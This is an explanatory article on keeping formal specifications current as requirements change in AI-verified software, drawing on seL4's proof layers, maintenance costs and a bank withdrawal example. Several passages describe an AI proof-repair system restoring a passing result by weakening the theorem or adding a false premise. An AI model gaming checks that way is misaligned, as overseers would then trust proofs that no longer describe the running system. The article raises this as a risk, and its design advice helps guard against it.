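# Maintaining formal specifications when requirements change in software verified by AI

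## What a verified codebase contains and what can go out of date

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. A proof covers every input and every order of events that can arise in a mathematical model of the machine, whereas testing covers only chosen inputs. A proof can therefore rule out whole classes of error, such as writes beyond the end of an array. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic protocol software.

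The kernel is seL4, a microkernel: the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, cut down to roughly 10,000 lines of code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification, and its developers have maintained and extended that proof ever since. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, counts autonomous aircraft and mass-produced electric cars among the systems that run on it. Even so, Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a set of slides by one of the seL4 verifiers, warns against reading "verified" as "0 bugs". What the word does mean depends on how the parts of a verified codebase fit together:

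- Requirements are what people want from the system in the world. Most of them exist only in ordinary language, and some exist only in people's heads.
- The specification is a formal statement of what the code must do. It tries to capture the requirements.
- Environment assumptions are statements about hardware, compiler, callers or surrounding software that the proof uses without proving them.
- The code is what runs.
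- The proof is a chain of logical steps that ends in a theorem. The theorem statement is the claim that the proof establishes, including its premises and every definition it uses.
- The proof assistant is a program, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, that checks each step of the proof.

### The two claims

Anyone who relies on a verified system relies on two claims. One is that the code, given the environment assumptions, meets the specification. A machine checks this. The other is that the specification, given certain facts about the world, satisfies the requirements, and here people have to judge. With A for the environment assumptions, C for the code, S for the specification, W for the facts about the world and R for the requirements, the claims are:

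A and C together imply S.

W and S together imply R.

If both implications hold, and A and W are true, then running the code gives people what they asked for.

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the relation between W, S and R in the 1990s. Zave writes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that they began because they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what requirements were. They published their first joint paper on the subject in 1992 and the full framework in 1997, in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000), which Jackson and Zave co-wrote, condensed the framework. Zave holds that the environment matters so much for requirements that "it is the only thing", because people want something to happen in the world and the computer is a means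 to it.

For example, a requirement for a lift might be that the doors start to open within half a second when a passenger presses the open-doors button at a floor. The controller has access only to signals on wires, not to passengers or doors, so its specification might be that it switches on the door motor within 0.1 seconds of a signal from the button. Meeting this specification satisfies the requirement because of two facts about the lift: a press produces the signal at once, and the doors start to move within 0.4 seconds of the motor switching on. If the owner then fits heavier doors that take 0.7 seconds to start moving, passengers wait up to 0.8 seconds. The lift no longer meets the requirement, although the controller still meets its specification.

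Someone also has to decide what the formal terms refer to. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on the 1997 paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. For example, a person has to connect the name "ButtonSignal" to a particular wire, and no proof assistant can check that connection.

The seL4 developers Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that formal proof can never fully establish whether a team has built "the right system", because that idea exists in people's minds and has no formal definition. Proof can still provide strong evidence that the system has some of the properties people want.

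### Refinement, invariants and preconditions

Three parts of the proof matter to a maintainer because a software change can break each one in a different way.

A concrete description refines a more abstract one if the abstract one allows every behaviour of the concrete one. For example, seL4's scheduler chooses which program thread to run next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the more detailed design, it searches queues in order of priority. The abstract specification permits every choice the design can make, so the design refines it. To prove refinement, the verifiers define a correspondence between concrete and abstract states. They then show that, from any pair of corresponding states, each concrete step has a matching abstract step that leads to corresponding states again.

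Refinement allows the concrete side to do less than the abstract side permits, so a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would also refine this part of the abstract specification, though no user would accept it. The priority rule first appears in the more detailed design. Anyone who wants a guarantee about priorities therefore has to know which description contains that rule.

An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state and that the proofs rely on. If the scheduler keeps its threads in a doubly linked list, where each entry points to the next one and back to the previous one, an invariant might be that all the back links point to the right entries. The verifiers must show that no pointer operation in the kernel damages the list, even one unrelated to scheduling. Inserting an entry briefly breaks the property, and the proof must show that the insertion restores it.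 By 2014 seL4 had more than 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another.

A precondition is what must be true before an operation runs for its guarantee to apply. For example, creating a new kernel object in free memory is safe only if the object fits wholly inside the free region and overlaps nothing else. Most seL4 system calls first check the caller's arguments and authority, which establishes the preconditions, and then enter an execution phase that never fails. When verified code calls other verified code, the proof must show that the caller has met the precondition, but if the caller is outside the proof, the precondition becomes an environment assumption. seL4 avoids this for ordinary user programs because its proof allows for any behaviour by them, including buggy or malicious behaviour. The proof of a library that did not check its inputs would depend on every calling program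 meeting the library's preconditions.

Some environment assumptions remain even for seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of caches, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. It also lists devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, as many network and disk controllers can. The proof is sound only if such devices are absent or do not misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel. Anyone who adds one to a product therefore has to verify its driver, even though the kernel has not changed.

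### The layers of the seL4 proof

A small program might have one specification and one proof. seL4 has a stack of descriptions, each with a formal link to the next.

| Layer | What it contains | Link to the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Limits on what one program can change, learn or gain authority over | Proof in Isabelle that the abstract specification enforces these limits, under stated conditions |
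| Abstract specification | The effect of every system call, interrupt and memory fault, without the method | Refinement proof in Isabelle |
| Design (the "executable specification") | Algorithms and data structures | Refinement proof in Isabelle |
| C code | The production kernel, with a formal meaning for each C construct it uses | Refinement proof by automatic tools, function by function |
| Binary | The instructions that the processor executes | None: a formal model of the processor stands in for the hardware |

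If the C code refines the design and the design refines the abstract specification, the C code also refines the abstract specification. Many properties proved of the abstract specification therefore hold for the code without a second proof. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2014 that working on the abstract specification had reduced the effort of the security proofs at least tenfold. The link between the C code and the binary depends on several automatic provers outside Isabelle, so it offers a little less assurance than the other links, but it removes the need to trust the compiler.

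The middle layers need less human scrutiny than their size suggests. A tool produces the design layer from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. An error in that translation could not go undetected, because the C code has to refine the design layer and the design layer has to refine the abstract specification. People still have to judge the descriptions at the top and the assumptions about the machine at the bottom.

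Not every version of seL4 has the full set of proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the properties proved for each hardware platform, and none of these configurations covers start-up or the hardware unit that translates memory addresses for devices. The list also changes as new proofs are completed. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced that Proofcraft had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, after earlier proofs of functional correctness and integrity. A claim that seL4 is verified is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the configuration and the property.

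### Why the proof still passes

A specification is stale when it no longer matches the requirements or rests on an assumption that has become false. Rerunning the proof will not reveal this, because the proof assistant checks only the code, the specification, the formal environment assumptions, and the proof. If someone edits the code, proof steps that depended on the old version usually fail, and the maintainer gets an error message. But if nobody has edited any of these files, the result will be the same even if the requirements or the hardware have changed.

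seL4's developers met a small case of this on a development board that produced frequent spurious interrupts. (An interrupt is a signal by which a device asks for the processor's attention, and software can mask the ones it does not want.) In the formal model a masked interrupt never arrives, so any code that handles one is dead code and ought to go. On the board such interrupts kept arriving. The mismatch lay between the model and the hardware, where no proof step could catch it, and the remedy that Klein and colleagues proposed in 2014 was to revise the model so that it includes the faulty behaviour. Supporting information can also disappear. seL4 once had a current analysis of the longest time that any system call could take on an Arm processor. It went stale, Heiser reports, because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and the team has since redone the analysis for open-source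 RISC-V processors.

The proof assistant is less likely to cause problems. Isabelle's soundness depends on a small core of code, and a separate checker can recheck the finished proof. The seL4 Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the environment assumptions instead.

Reviewers also concentrate on the specification because it is short. In 2009, seL4's abstract specification had 4,900 lines, while all the Isabelle text, including libraries and generated proofs, had about 200,000, or about forty for each line of specification. The proof base has since passed a million lines. A specification can be short because it gives the result of an operation, not the method. The proof has to cover the method in every branch of the code and show that the invariants hold at each point. Proving invariants took 80% of the effort in the step from abstract specification to design.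 Isabelle has checked the proof, so nobody needs to reread it to know that it is valid.

The abstract specification's 4,900 lines of logic are hard to keep in mind all at once, and Klein and colleagues conceded in 2014 that reading them is not enough to convince oneself that seL4 enforces security. This was the reason for the security layer. To apply its integrity theorem, a system designer draws up a policy, in effect a graph of which groups of programs and data have what authority over which others, and checks that it satisfies a few conditions, one of which is that no group may pass authority to another. The designer then has to judge one graph instead of thousands of lines. But someone must still read the definition of integrity and agree that it captures what users mean by the word, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* acknowledges that users may have expectations that no proved property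 yet captures.

### What "AI-verified" means

In AI-verified software, AI writes or repairs the code and the proofs, a proof assistant checks them, and people are responsible for the specification. This gives a stronger guarantee than an AI system's own judgment that the software is correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks proof-writing suits language models particularly well because even if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. He expects the difficulty to move to the specification, where people must work out whether the properties proved are the ones they cared about.

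Kleppmann's argument covers invalid proofs but not valid proofs of the wrong theorem. If an AI system may edit definitions and premises as well as proof steps, it can restore a passing result by making the theorem easier, and the proof assistant will accept the new theorem too. Responsibility for the specification therefore has to include the environment assumptions and every definition in the theorem statement. Kleppmann also imagines AI helping to write specifications by translating between ordinary and formal language. He recognises that subtleties may get lost in translation and calls this a manageable risk. It is less obviously manageable in a system that changes every month, because people would have to check the translation each time.

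How can maintainers keep an AI-verified system's specification consistent with its requirements and the world as both change? If AI takes over repairing the proofs, will revising the specification become the lasting human bottleneck?

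## Sorting a change: code, specification, assumption or goal

A change may reach a maintainer as a feature request, a faster algorithm, a move to new servers, a fraud report or a new release of the proof assistant. Before anyone edits a file, the maintainer has to work out which part of the verified codebase the change has made wrong. If only the proof is wrong, AI can repair it. But repairing the proof is not enough if the change has made the specification, an environment assumption or the threat model out of date. The threat model states what an attacker can do and observe, and what the system has to protect.

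A small example covers all of these cases. A bank has a verified operation, withdraw, that takes an amount a. With b for the balance before the call and b′ for the balance after it, the specification is:

- Precondition: a is a positive whole number.
- Guarantee: if b ≥ a, then b′ = b − a and the operation reports success. Otherwise b′ = b and it reports a refusal.
- Invariant: b ≥ 0, so the balance is never negative.

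The proof also assumes that each call finishes before the next one begins. The bank requires that customers can withdraw the money they have and no more, and that money leaves an account only when its owner asks.

### The four questions

The maintainer asks four questions about every change, in this order:

| Question | Example | What to edit if the answer is yes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
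| Does observable behaviour change? | (b) The bank allows an overdraft of 50 | The specification and its invariants, then the code and proofs | The people responsible for the requirements, after consulting those who maintain the callers |
| Does an environment assumption stop being true? | (c) Two withdrawals run at the same time | The assumption and the formal model behind it, or code that makes the assumption true again | Engineers who know how the system runs in practice |
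| Does the attacker gain an ability? | (d) An attacker resends a valid request | The threat model and the security property, then usually the specification and code | The people responsible for security |
| Does only the proof, or its tools, still need work? | (a) Faster code gives the same results | Proof steps | A proof engineer or an AI system, with the proof assistant as judge |

The question about the proof comes last because a maintainer must rule out the other cases before answering yes to it. Proof repair is the only case that needs no judgment about the world, and only if the repair leaves the theorem statement unchanged.

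After answering yes to one question, the maintainer still needs to ask the rest, because one change can have several effects. If the bank moves `withdraw` from a single branch terminal to the internet, two calls can arrive at once, and attackers can record requests and resend them.

Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, sort changes differently, by where they begin. Their dimensions are code (new features, new hardware platforms, refactoring, optimisation), proof (new properties, or tidier and faster proofs) and technology (an update to the proof assistant). This suits their aim of building proofs that survive change, but a maintainer can't use it to work out who has to decide on a change. A new system call and an optimisation are both code changes, yet only the system call alters the specification. Among proof changes, rewriting a slow proof leaves the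 theorem unchanged, but proving a new property adds a claim that somebody has to judge.

Technology changes usually require changes only to proofs. For example, an update to a standard library can break proofs that use it, according to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering. But a change to formal infrastructure can affect specifications too. When the developers of CompCert, the verified C compiler, revised its formal model of memory, they changed both specifications and proofs.

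Klein and Kolanski leave implementation errors out of their dimensions, though they note that the specification may change. Their list also has no obvious place for a new kind of attacker, or for old code that callers start using in a new way, and these are the changes most likely to leave every proof passing.

### (a) Faster code with the same behaviour

Suppose `withdraw` used to find an account by searching a list and now uses an index. It still gives the same result for every balance and amount, so the specification doesn't change. The proof steps about the search may fail, but AI can rewrite them.

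A code change breaks more of a proof when more of the proof refers to how the code works. Klein and Kolanski credit seL4's abstract specification with making the security proofs robust against many optimisations. Proofs closer to the code are more likely to break. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) describes verifying a kernel while its developers kept changing it. Some proofs survived small code changes, but in general the verifiers had to adapt both the proofs and the annotations in the code. They used a regression test to find out which finished proofs still held.

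Someone still has to decide what counts as observable. The withdraw specification does not mention time, but a caller with a deadline may depend on how long a withdrawal takes. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) points out that a slower version can break the programs that use it, even though developers usually class performance as "non-functional". If the new index takes longer to reject a missing account than to find a real one, an attacker who measures response times could also learn which accounts exist. Whether that matters depends on the threat model, so the question about attackers applies even to an optimisation.

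### (b) An overdraft, and the test for a compatible revision

The bank now decides that customers may overdraw by up to 50. Withdrawing 120 from a balance of 100 now gives −20, where the old operation would have refused the withdrawal and left the balance at 100. For a balance b and a withdrawal amount a, the new guarantee is that the resulting balance b′ equals b − a if b + 50 ≥ a, and b otherwise. The invariant "balance is never negative" no longer holds, and b ≥ −50 replaces it. Only the bank can set the limit or decide whether fees may push a customer past it.

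The maintainer then needs to know whether the revision is compatible with the old specification, meaning that everything callers could rely on before is still true. The standard test comes from object-oriented programming. In 1994 Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, asked when an object of one type can stand in for an object of another without upsetting any program that uses it. The same reasoning applies when a new version of an operation replaces an old one. A revision is compatible if three implications hold:

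The old precondition implies the new precondition.

The old precondition and the new guarantee together imply the old guarantee.

The new invariants imply the old invariants.

The new precondition is no stricter than the old one, and the new guarantee is no weaker wherever the old guarantee applied. Liskov and Wing's own rule was slightly more demanding, requiring the new guarantee to imply the old one in every case. *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions* (2011) explains that the looser form is enough because a caller depends on the guarantee only when its call meets the precondition.

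A stricter precondition fails the test even if the guarantee stays the same. *Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* (2013) gives the example of a car whose brakes work at any speed and a replacement whose brakes work only below 160 km/h. The replacement meets the same guarantee below that speed, but a driver at 170 km/h loses the working brakes that the original provided.

Loosening a precondition can also break existing programs. Liskov and Wing describe an on-screen window that can move only to the northeast. If a new version accepts moves in any direction, every old call still works, but a program that relied on the window never moving back can go wrong. They therefore also require a revision to preserve history properties, which relate an earlier state to a later one.

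The overdraft passes the precondition check, since any positive amount is still acceptable. It fails the guarantee check because, for b = 100 and a = 120, the old guarantee requires a final balance of 100 and the new one gives −20. The results differ whenever a is greater than b but no greater than b + 50. The invariant check fails too, because a balance of at least −50 can be below 0.

Suppose the bank adds a read-only call that returns the balance. The old operations keep their specifications, and a call that changes nothing cannot break an invariant or a history property, so the addition passes the test. The specification still grows by one entry, and someone has to decide who may use the new call. The test does not cover secrecy, so a call that shows a customer's balance to a stranger would also pass.

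Leaving withdraw alone and adding a separate operation for overdrafts would not prevent the bank's failure if both operations act on the same accounts. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, lists this kind of addition as a way to avoid breaking other people's programs, though it bloats the interface. But a program that only calls withdraw could still find a balance of −20 left by somebody else's overdraft. Liskov and Wing designed their definition with this problem in mind. Most earlier definitions ignored extra operations, which is safe only when nobody else can change the same object.

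A better option is to give each account its own overdraft limit, L, and use b + L ≥ a as the condition for paying out. If existing accounts keep a limit of 0, the old specification still holds for them, and callers that use only those accounts keep their guarantees.

The test is a logical claim, so a machine can check a proof of it. Beringer and Appel, in *Abstraction and Subsumption in Modular Verification of C Programs*, define it as a relation between two function specifications. If the relation holds, any function that satisfies the first specification can be used wherever a program requires the second. *QCP* (2025) presents a C verification tool that lets a function have one primary specification and several secondary ones, and generates the conditions that must be proved to show that the secondary ones follow from the primary. A maintainer could keep the old specification of withdraw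 as a secondary one, and any revision that contradicted it would then leave a condition that nobody could prove. This check covers only behavior that somebody has written into the old specification. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* describes making specifications complete enough to detect breaking changes, yet still usable, as an open challenge.

### What a failure means for callers and their proofs

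Leavens and Naumann (2015), in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning*, proved for a sequential, Java-like language that passing a test of this kind is necessary and sufficient for reasoning from the old specification to stay valid. If a revision passes, the proofs of verified callers remain valid and nobody has to reread them. If it fails, this is no longer guaranteed, though some callers may still work correctly. After the overdraft change, a program that reads the balance first and never withdraws more than that amount will behave as before. But a reporting program that stores balances as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which cannot be negative, will turn −20 into 4,294,967,276.

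Rerunning each verified caller's proof against the new specification shows whether the change breaks it. A proof that used b ≥ 0 will fail unless the weaker bound of −50 is enough for it. Each failure may need only a different proof, or the caller may have to change its behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the caller's specification may change too, and then its own callers need checking. The old theorem about withdraw remains true of the old code, but a proof that cites it no longer describes the program that runs.

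Unverified callers produce no error message, so somebody has to find them and tell their owners. The formal work helps with this only by describing exactly what changed.

A failed test does not mean the revision is a mistake either. The bank wanted different behaviour, so the new specification had to contradict the old one somewhere.

### (c) Two withdrawals at once

An account holds 100, and two withdrawals of 80 arrive on different servers. Both servers read a balance of 100, find that it covers 80, and write back 20, so the bank has paid out 160. If the withdrawals had run one after the other, the second would have been refused because the balance was only 20.

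The code and the specification have not changed, but the assumption that each call finishes before the next begins is now false. The proof still passes because its model of the machine never has two calls in progress. The invariant also holds, since the recorded balance is 20, so an alarm for negative balances would not go off. The compatibility test does not help here because there is only one version of the specification to compare, and because Liskov and Wing assume that operations exclude one another.

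Current work commonly makes this assumption. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build machine-checked proofs of memory safety for 259 C functions. Their theorem about sequences of calls to a library covers only calls that neither overlap nor nest. This limit is reasonable provided somebody checks that the programs using the library stay within it.

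Engineers who know the servers have to find out whether calls can overlap. If they can, the team can make the assumption true again, for instance with a lock that allows only one withdrawal at a time on each account, and leave the specification of withdraw unchanged. The existing proof cannot show that the lock works, because its model has no simultaneous calls and a broken lock would pass too. Showing that requires a separate proof about concurrency or another kind of check. The team can instead drop the assumption and prove withdraw correct for every way in which calls can overlap, which needs a different model and usually much more work.

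### (d) A valid request, sent twice

The owner of an account holding 100 sends a properly signed request to withdraw 40. An attacker who cannot forge a signature copies the request and sends it again. The balance drops to 60 and then to 20, so the owner loses 80 after asking to withdraw only 40. Each step still meets the specification exactly, and no calls overlap.

The seL4 developers warn on their website that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The bank meant that money should leave only when the owner asks. The specification describes one withdrawal at a time and has no term to distinguish a resent request from a second request for 40, so a stricter rule about balances would not help.

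The maintainer therefore starts with the threat model, which now has to allow an attacker to record and resend messages. The maintainer then adds a security property covering whole sequences of calls, which is that each request takes effect at most once. To make this provable, the specification needs a new term, such as a unique identifier in every request, and a rule that a request with a used identifier changes nothing. The maintainer then has to change the code to store the identifiers, and finally update the proofs.

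This revision also fails the compatibility test against the old specification. For a balance of 60 and a repeated request for 40, the old guarantee gives 20 and the new one gives 60. That difference is the purpose of the change, but every caller now has to supply identifiers. The people responsible for security also have to decide how long the bank keeps the identifiers. If the bank discards them after a day, an attacker can repeat a request once that day has passed.

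### Mistaking a false assumption for a broken proof step

Suppose the bank's verifiers learn about the simultaneous withdrawals and switch to a model in which calls can overlap. The proof of withdraw now fails at the step that requires the balance to still equal the value the code read a moment earlier. The error message looks much like the one that followed the faster search in (a), so the maintainer passes it to an AI system as a routine repair. If the system may edit premises, it can make the proof pass by adding the premise that no other call changes the balance in the meantime. This premise makes the old false assumption explicit, but it is still false, and two simultaneous withdrawals of 80 will still pay out 160.

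The cases differ in whether the failed proof step is true of the running system. After the change to a faster search, the fact the proof needs is still true, so the repair only has to find another way to prove it. With overlapping calls, the fact is false, as a run with a balance of 100 and two withdrawals of 80 demonstrates. No sound repair can prove a false statement, so the search for a counterexample should come first.

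Li and colleagues build a version of this check into Accord, their AI verification system. When a proof fails, the agent distinguishes three cases. If a lemma or proof strategy is missing, it continues with the same specification. If the specification seems to have a gap, it must reassess the informal argument and try to construct counterexamples before revising anything. If it confirms a defect in the code, it reports the defect and may not revise the specification to hide it. Any new precondition needs an explanation of why callers should have to meet it and which intended uses it rules out. People review these preconditions before accepting the result.

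A fault in openHiTLS, an open-source cryptographic library, shows the value of asking what a precondition rules out. Accord generated a specification for a function that stores random input for a digital signature, and its precondition required the caller to choose the signature algorithm first. The function's own proof did not need that condition. A reviewer investigated and found that the code also accepted the calls in the opposite order. In simplified form, a caller could store an empty buffer and then choose an algorithm that expected 16 bytes, and a later call would read 16 bytes from the empty buffer. The library's developers have since fixed the fault. If the reviewer had treated the precondition as a routine detail, the proof would have passed and the fault would have stayed in the code.

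## Adding and changing features: the seL4 maintenance record

A maintainer who has classified a change knows which files to edit, but not how much work will follow. The seL4 project offers unusually detailed evidence about that work. In 2014, Klein and colleagues described seL4 as the only verified code base of around 10,000 lines that was still evolving, and its developers have published how much effort several of their changes took.

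### What individual changes cost

| Change | Size of the change | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day to write | 2–3 days |
| New system call that runs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls as one step | 1 day to design and write | Under 1 person-week |
| Fast path for messages between programs | A substantial optimisation | About 5 person-months |
| Reply capabilities, a new way for a program to answer a call | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
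| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5–2 person-years |

The figures for the new system call and the two largest changes come from the 2009 paper by Klein and colleagues, and those for the optimisations come from the 2014 paper. In both papers, the developers warned that they could not quantify the effort of change in general, so the table records individual cases and does not predict how much effort another change would take.

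Small changes took only days longer to re-verify than to write. Sometimes the proofs saved work. In one case, the team used its invariants to cut an optimisation from about 20 lines of code to one.

The amount of code affected by the two largest changes was a poor guide to the effort of re-verifying them. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces modified about 12% of the existing Haskell prototype and added another 37%. Re-verification took about 32% of the time the team had previously spent on verification. Reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code and took about 17% of the original proof effort. Relative to the code affected, reply capabilities took at least five times as much effort.

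### Why cost follows the invariants

Every kernel operation must preserve every invariant. In simplified terms, a kernel with m operations and n invariants needs m × n checks, regardless of how many lines of code it has. A new operation adds n checks, and a new invariant adds m. Rewriting an existing invariant means redoing its m checks and any other proofs that relied on the old wording.

This explains why the new system call took little effort. It only combined existing calls, and the team had already shown that those preserve the invariants. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces needed only minor adjustments to old invariants but added many new ones, and the team had to prove that the whole kernel interface preserved them.

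Adding reply capabilities required changes to some existing invariants. A capability in seL4 is an unforgeable token that gives its holder authority over an object. When one program calls another, the kernel now creates a single-use reply capability that lets the receiver answer, and deletes it after the answer. Creating or deleting a capability safely requires many preconditions. The kernel had previously done both only in carefully controlled places, but now it also did them while delivering messages. The team had to prove the preconditions on many new code paths, and some turned out to be false there. In those cases, the team wrote special-case proofs or changed the invariants, which meant proving the changed invariants again for the whole kernel.

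One of the reply-capability invariants requires a thread to be waiting for a reply if a reply capability to it exists anywhere in memory. An operation that never mentions reply capabilities could break this invariant, for example by waking the thread early. A maintainer can therefore estimate the effort of a change better by listing the invariants that mention the affected data than by counting lines.

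### Revising the specification without adding a feature

One of the most laborious specification changes on record gave users no new feature. The team wanted to prove confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn what it has no authority to read. But the abstract specification let the scheduler pick any ready thread, so a confidentiality proof about it would not carry over to the code. Suppose a kernel ran thread A whenever a secret bit was 0 and thread B whenever it was 1. The kernel would refine the specification, which permits either choice, yet anyone who saw which thread ran would learn the secret.

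The team therefore rewrote the abstract specification to remove every free choice that users could observe. Rewriting it and updating the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as much as the 20.4 person-months spent on the confidentiality proofs. The effort records do not separate these two tasks.

In the original verification, writing the abstract specification took about 4 person-months, and the proofs specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, or about 33 times as much effort. Proving that the design refined the abstract specification led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the design. About half of these changes corrected errors in algorithms or design, and the rest made verification more convenient. The later proof about the C code led to 78 more changes to the abstract specification and the design. Of these, 44 made the proof easier and 34 exposed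 limits that users needed to know about, such as the largest identifier for an address space.

Editing a specification to make a proof easier is therefore ordinary practice, and the seL4 team discussed such changes with the kernel's designers. An AI system that repairs proofs will have the same incentive to edit the specification. Banning all such edits would have blocked many legitimate ones in seL4, so somebody has to judge each edit.

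### Growth, and attempts to predict effort

seL4's Isabelle text grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 by 2014, more than 600,000 by 2017 and, as Klein and Kolanski reported, a million by 2021. The kernel stayed about the same size, so most of the growth came from additional properties, processor types and configurations.

Could a manager predict the effort from the specification? Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, summarised three studies of the seL4 proofs:

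- The size of the specification for each system call grew in proportion to the size of its C code. The correlation between the abstract specification and the code was 0.92. Function points, a standard way to estimate software size from requirements, hardly correlated with code size (0.19).
- The effort of writing a proof grew in proportion to its length. This held across large parts of the project and across 24 individual contributions, though the effort per line differed considerably between the two comparisons.
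- The length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. The researchers measured a statement's size by counting the definitions it used.

Together these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If a specification of size s takes effort ks², adding a piece of size d takes a further k(2sd + d²). Adding a piece of size 10 would take 2,100k if the specification started at size 100, and almost twice as much effort, 4,100k, if it started at 200.

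That calculation is an extrapolation, because the studies measured the effort of first proofs, not maintenance. The three studies measured different things, and nobody has shown that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a specification. In most cases, the quadratic relation was much weaker until the researchers ignored definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof never used. They argue that an experienced engineer could spot these definitions in advance, but the researchers identified them from finished proofs. In a wider study of about 200 Isabelle projects, the relation held well for only about 50, though many of the best fits were in software verification.

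### Which changes the team takes on

On the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) listed much the same sources of change in the kernel and its proofs as he and Kolanski did later. He said the verified code had not needed fixes for implementation bugs, which are a large part of ordinary maintenance. Recent releases fit his account. In the seL4 13.0.0 release notes (2024), the developers said every security-relevant fix concerned an unverified configuration or an unverified part of the kernel.

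Klein called predicting how much work re-proof will take "a bit of a black art". Many cases are easy to predict, but a change to something central can invalidate much of the proof. He had not seen this often, partly because the team tries to pick changes that suit the way seL4 works. The team tries features on an experimental branch without proofs, and some stay there a long time. It moves a change into the main kernel only after talking to the verifiers. Anyone who wants a verified feature outside the team's own plans has to provide enough funding.

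The published effort figures therefore describe only changes that passed this filter. A bank that needs an overdraft feature cannot drop it because it breaks an invariant, so the bank's average change may take more effort than seL4's. Its staff are also unlikely to match the seL4 team, which had spent about 9 person-years on its own proof tools and libraries before the maintenance phase began. One experienced engineer, working part time, verified the fast path. However, seL4 is a densely interconnected program, and a larger application with well-separated parts might confine changes better. We cannot tell from the seL4 figures which effect would be larger.

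### A small feature: SGISignalCap

A recent addition to seL4 shows how much of a verified codebase even a small feature can affect. A computer with several processor cores can run a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and these copies need a way to signal one another. Arm processors provide software-generated interrupts (SGIs), which let one core interrupt another. According to the seL4 14.0.0 release notes (2025), a program can now hold a capability to send a particular SGI to a particular core.

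Under the seL4 project's rules, anyone who wants to add a new type of capability must first publish a proposal. According to the proposal for this feature, it could stay small because programs on Arm could already receive these interrupts, so the kernel only needed a way to send them. In the C code, McLeod and Klein represented the capability with a field for the target core and a 4-bit field for the interrupt number.

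The formal work was much more extensive. In July 2025, the latest recorded change in seven of the seL4 proof repository's eleven proof directories concerned the new capability, SGISignalCap. Some of these changes involve capDL, a formal description of which program holds which capabilities. This description is more abstract than seL4's abstract specification, and seL4's *CapDL Refinement Proof* shows that the abstract specification refines it.

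| Part of the repository | Kind of edit | What changed for SGISignalCap |
|---|---|---|
| capDL specification | Specification | The new capability and the operation that uses it |
| Kernel invariants | Proof | Proofs for three Arm variants of the kernel |
| Access control and information flow | Proof | Security theorems for Arm, and an update to a RISC-V proof |
| capDL refinement | Mostly proof | Proofs about system calls and threads, and the translation between states |
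| System initialiser | Premise of a theorem | A condition that excludes the new capability |

The file histories separate specification edits from proof edits better than the effort records do. In seL4's capDL specification, the file about threads had not changed since March 2020, when somebody updated its licence notice. The matching proof file did change for SGISignalCap, because threads can hold capabilities and there was now one more kind. Developers also had to update an information-flow proof for RISC-V processors, although the feature exists only on Arm.

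However, directory names don't reliably indicate what an edit does. The file that translates abstract states into capDL states is in a proof directory, but the translation is part of the refinement theorem's statement. A reviewer who skipped everything under "proof" would miss a change to that statement.

Keeping the security proofs valid is also harder than the feature's size suggests. seL4's *Access Control Proof* shows that authority spreads only as capabilities allow, and that nobody can modify data without a capability to write to it. A new capability gives a program another way to affect something outside itself, so both theorems have to account for it.

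The developers left support for SGISignalCap in seL4's verified initialiser for later. The initialiser is a program that sets up the other programs and their capabilities when the system starts. Its theorem covers only system descriptions that meet a definition of "well-formed". In a commit headed *sys-init*, Klein excluded SGISignalCap from that definition, with a comment that it should eventually be allowed. Klein also added lemmas about the new operation for later use in the initialiser's proof.

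This exclusion did not affect existing systems, because none of them used the new capability. But a designer who uses SGISignalCap cannot rely on the initialiser's theorem, even though its proof passes. Klein documented the gap in the commit message and the file, so later readers can find it.

The repository contains little information about how much effort the work took. The commits all have the same timestamp, to the second, which is probably when somebody added the finished series.

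### A cross-cutting feature: mixed-criticality scheduling

A mixed-criticality system runs important and less important software on one processor, for example a flight controller next to a video recorder. The kernel must stop the recorder from using time that the controller needs. In seL4's mixed-criticality version, a program needs a capability for processor time as well as for memory. The kernel records each time budget in an object called a scheduling context. A program that calls a server can lend it this scheduling context, so the server's work uses the caller's time budget.

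Under mixed-criticality scheduling, sending a message can move a time budget from one thread to another, and the kernel has to keep track of budgets whenever a thread waits, replies or is deleted. Most of the kernel's other invariants already involve these operations. *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020) ranks kernel options by how easily a single seL4 proof could treat them as settings. It lists the memory addresses of the kernel's main structures as easy, the processor's word size as more challenging, and mixed-criticality scheduling and multicore support as "impossible".

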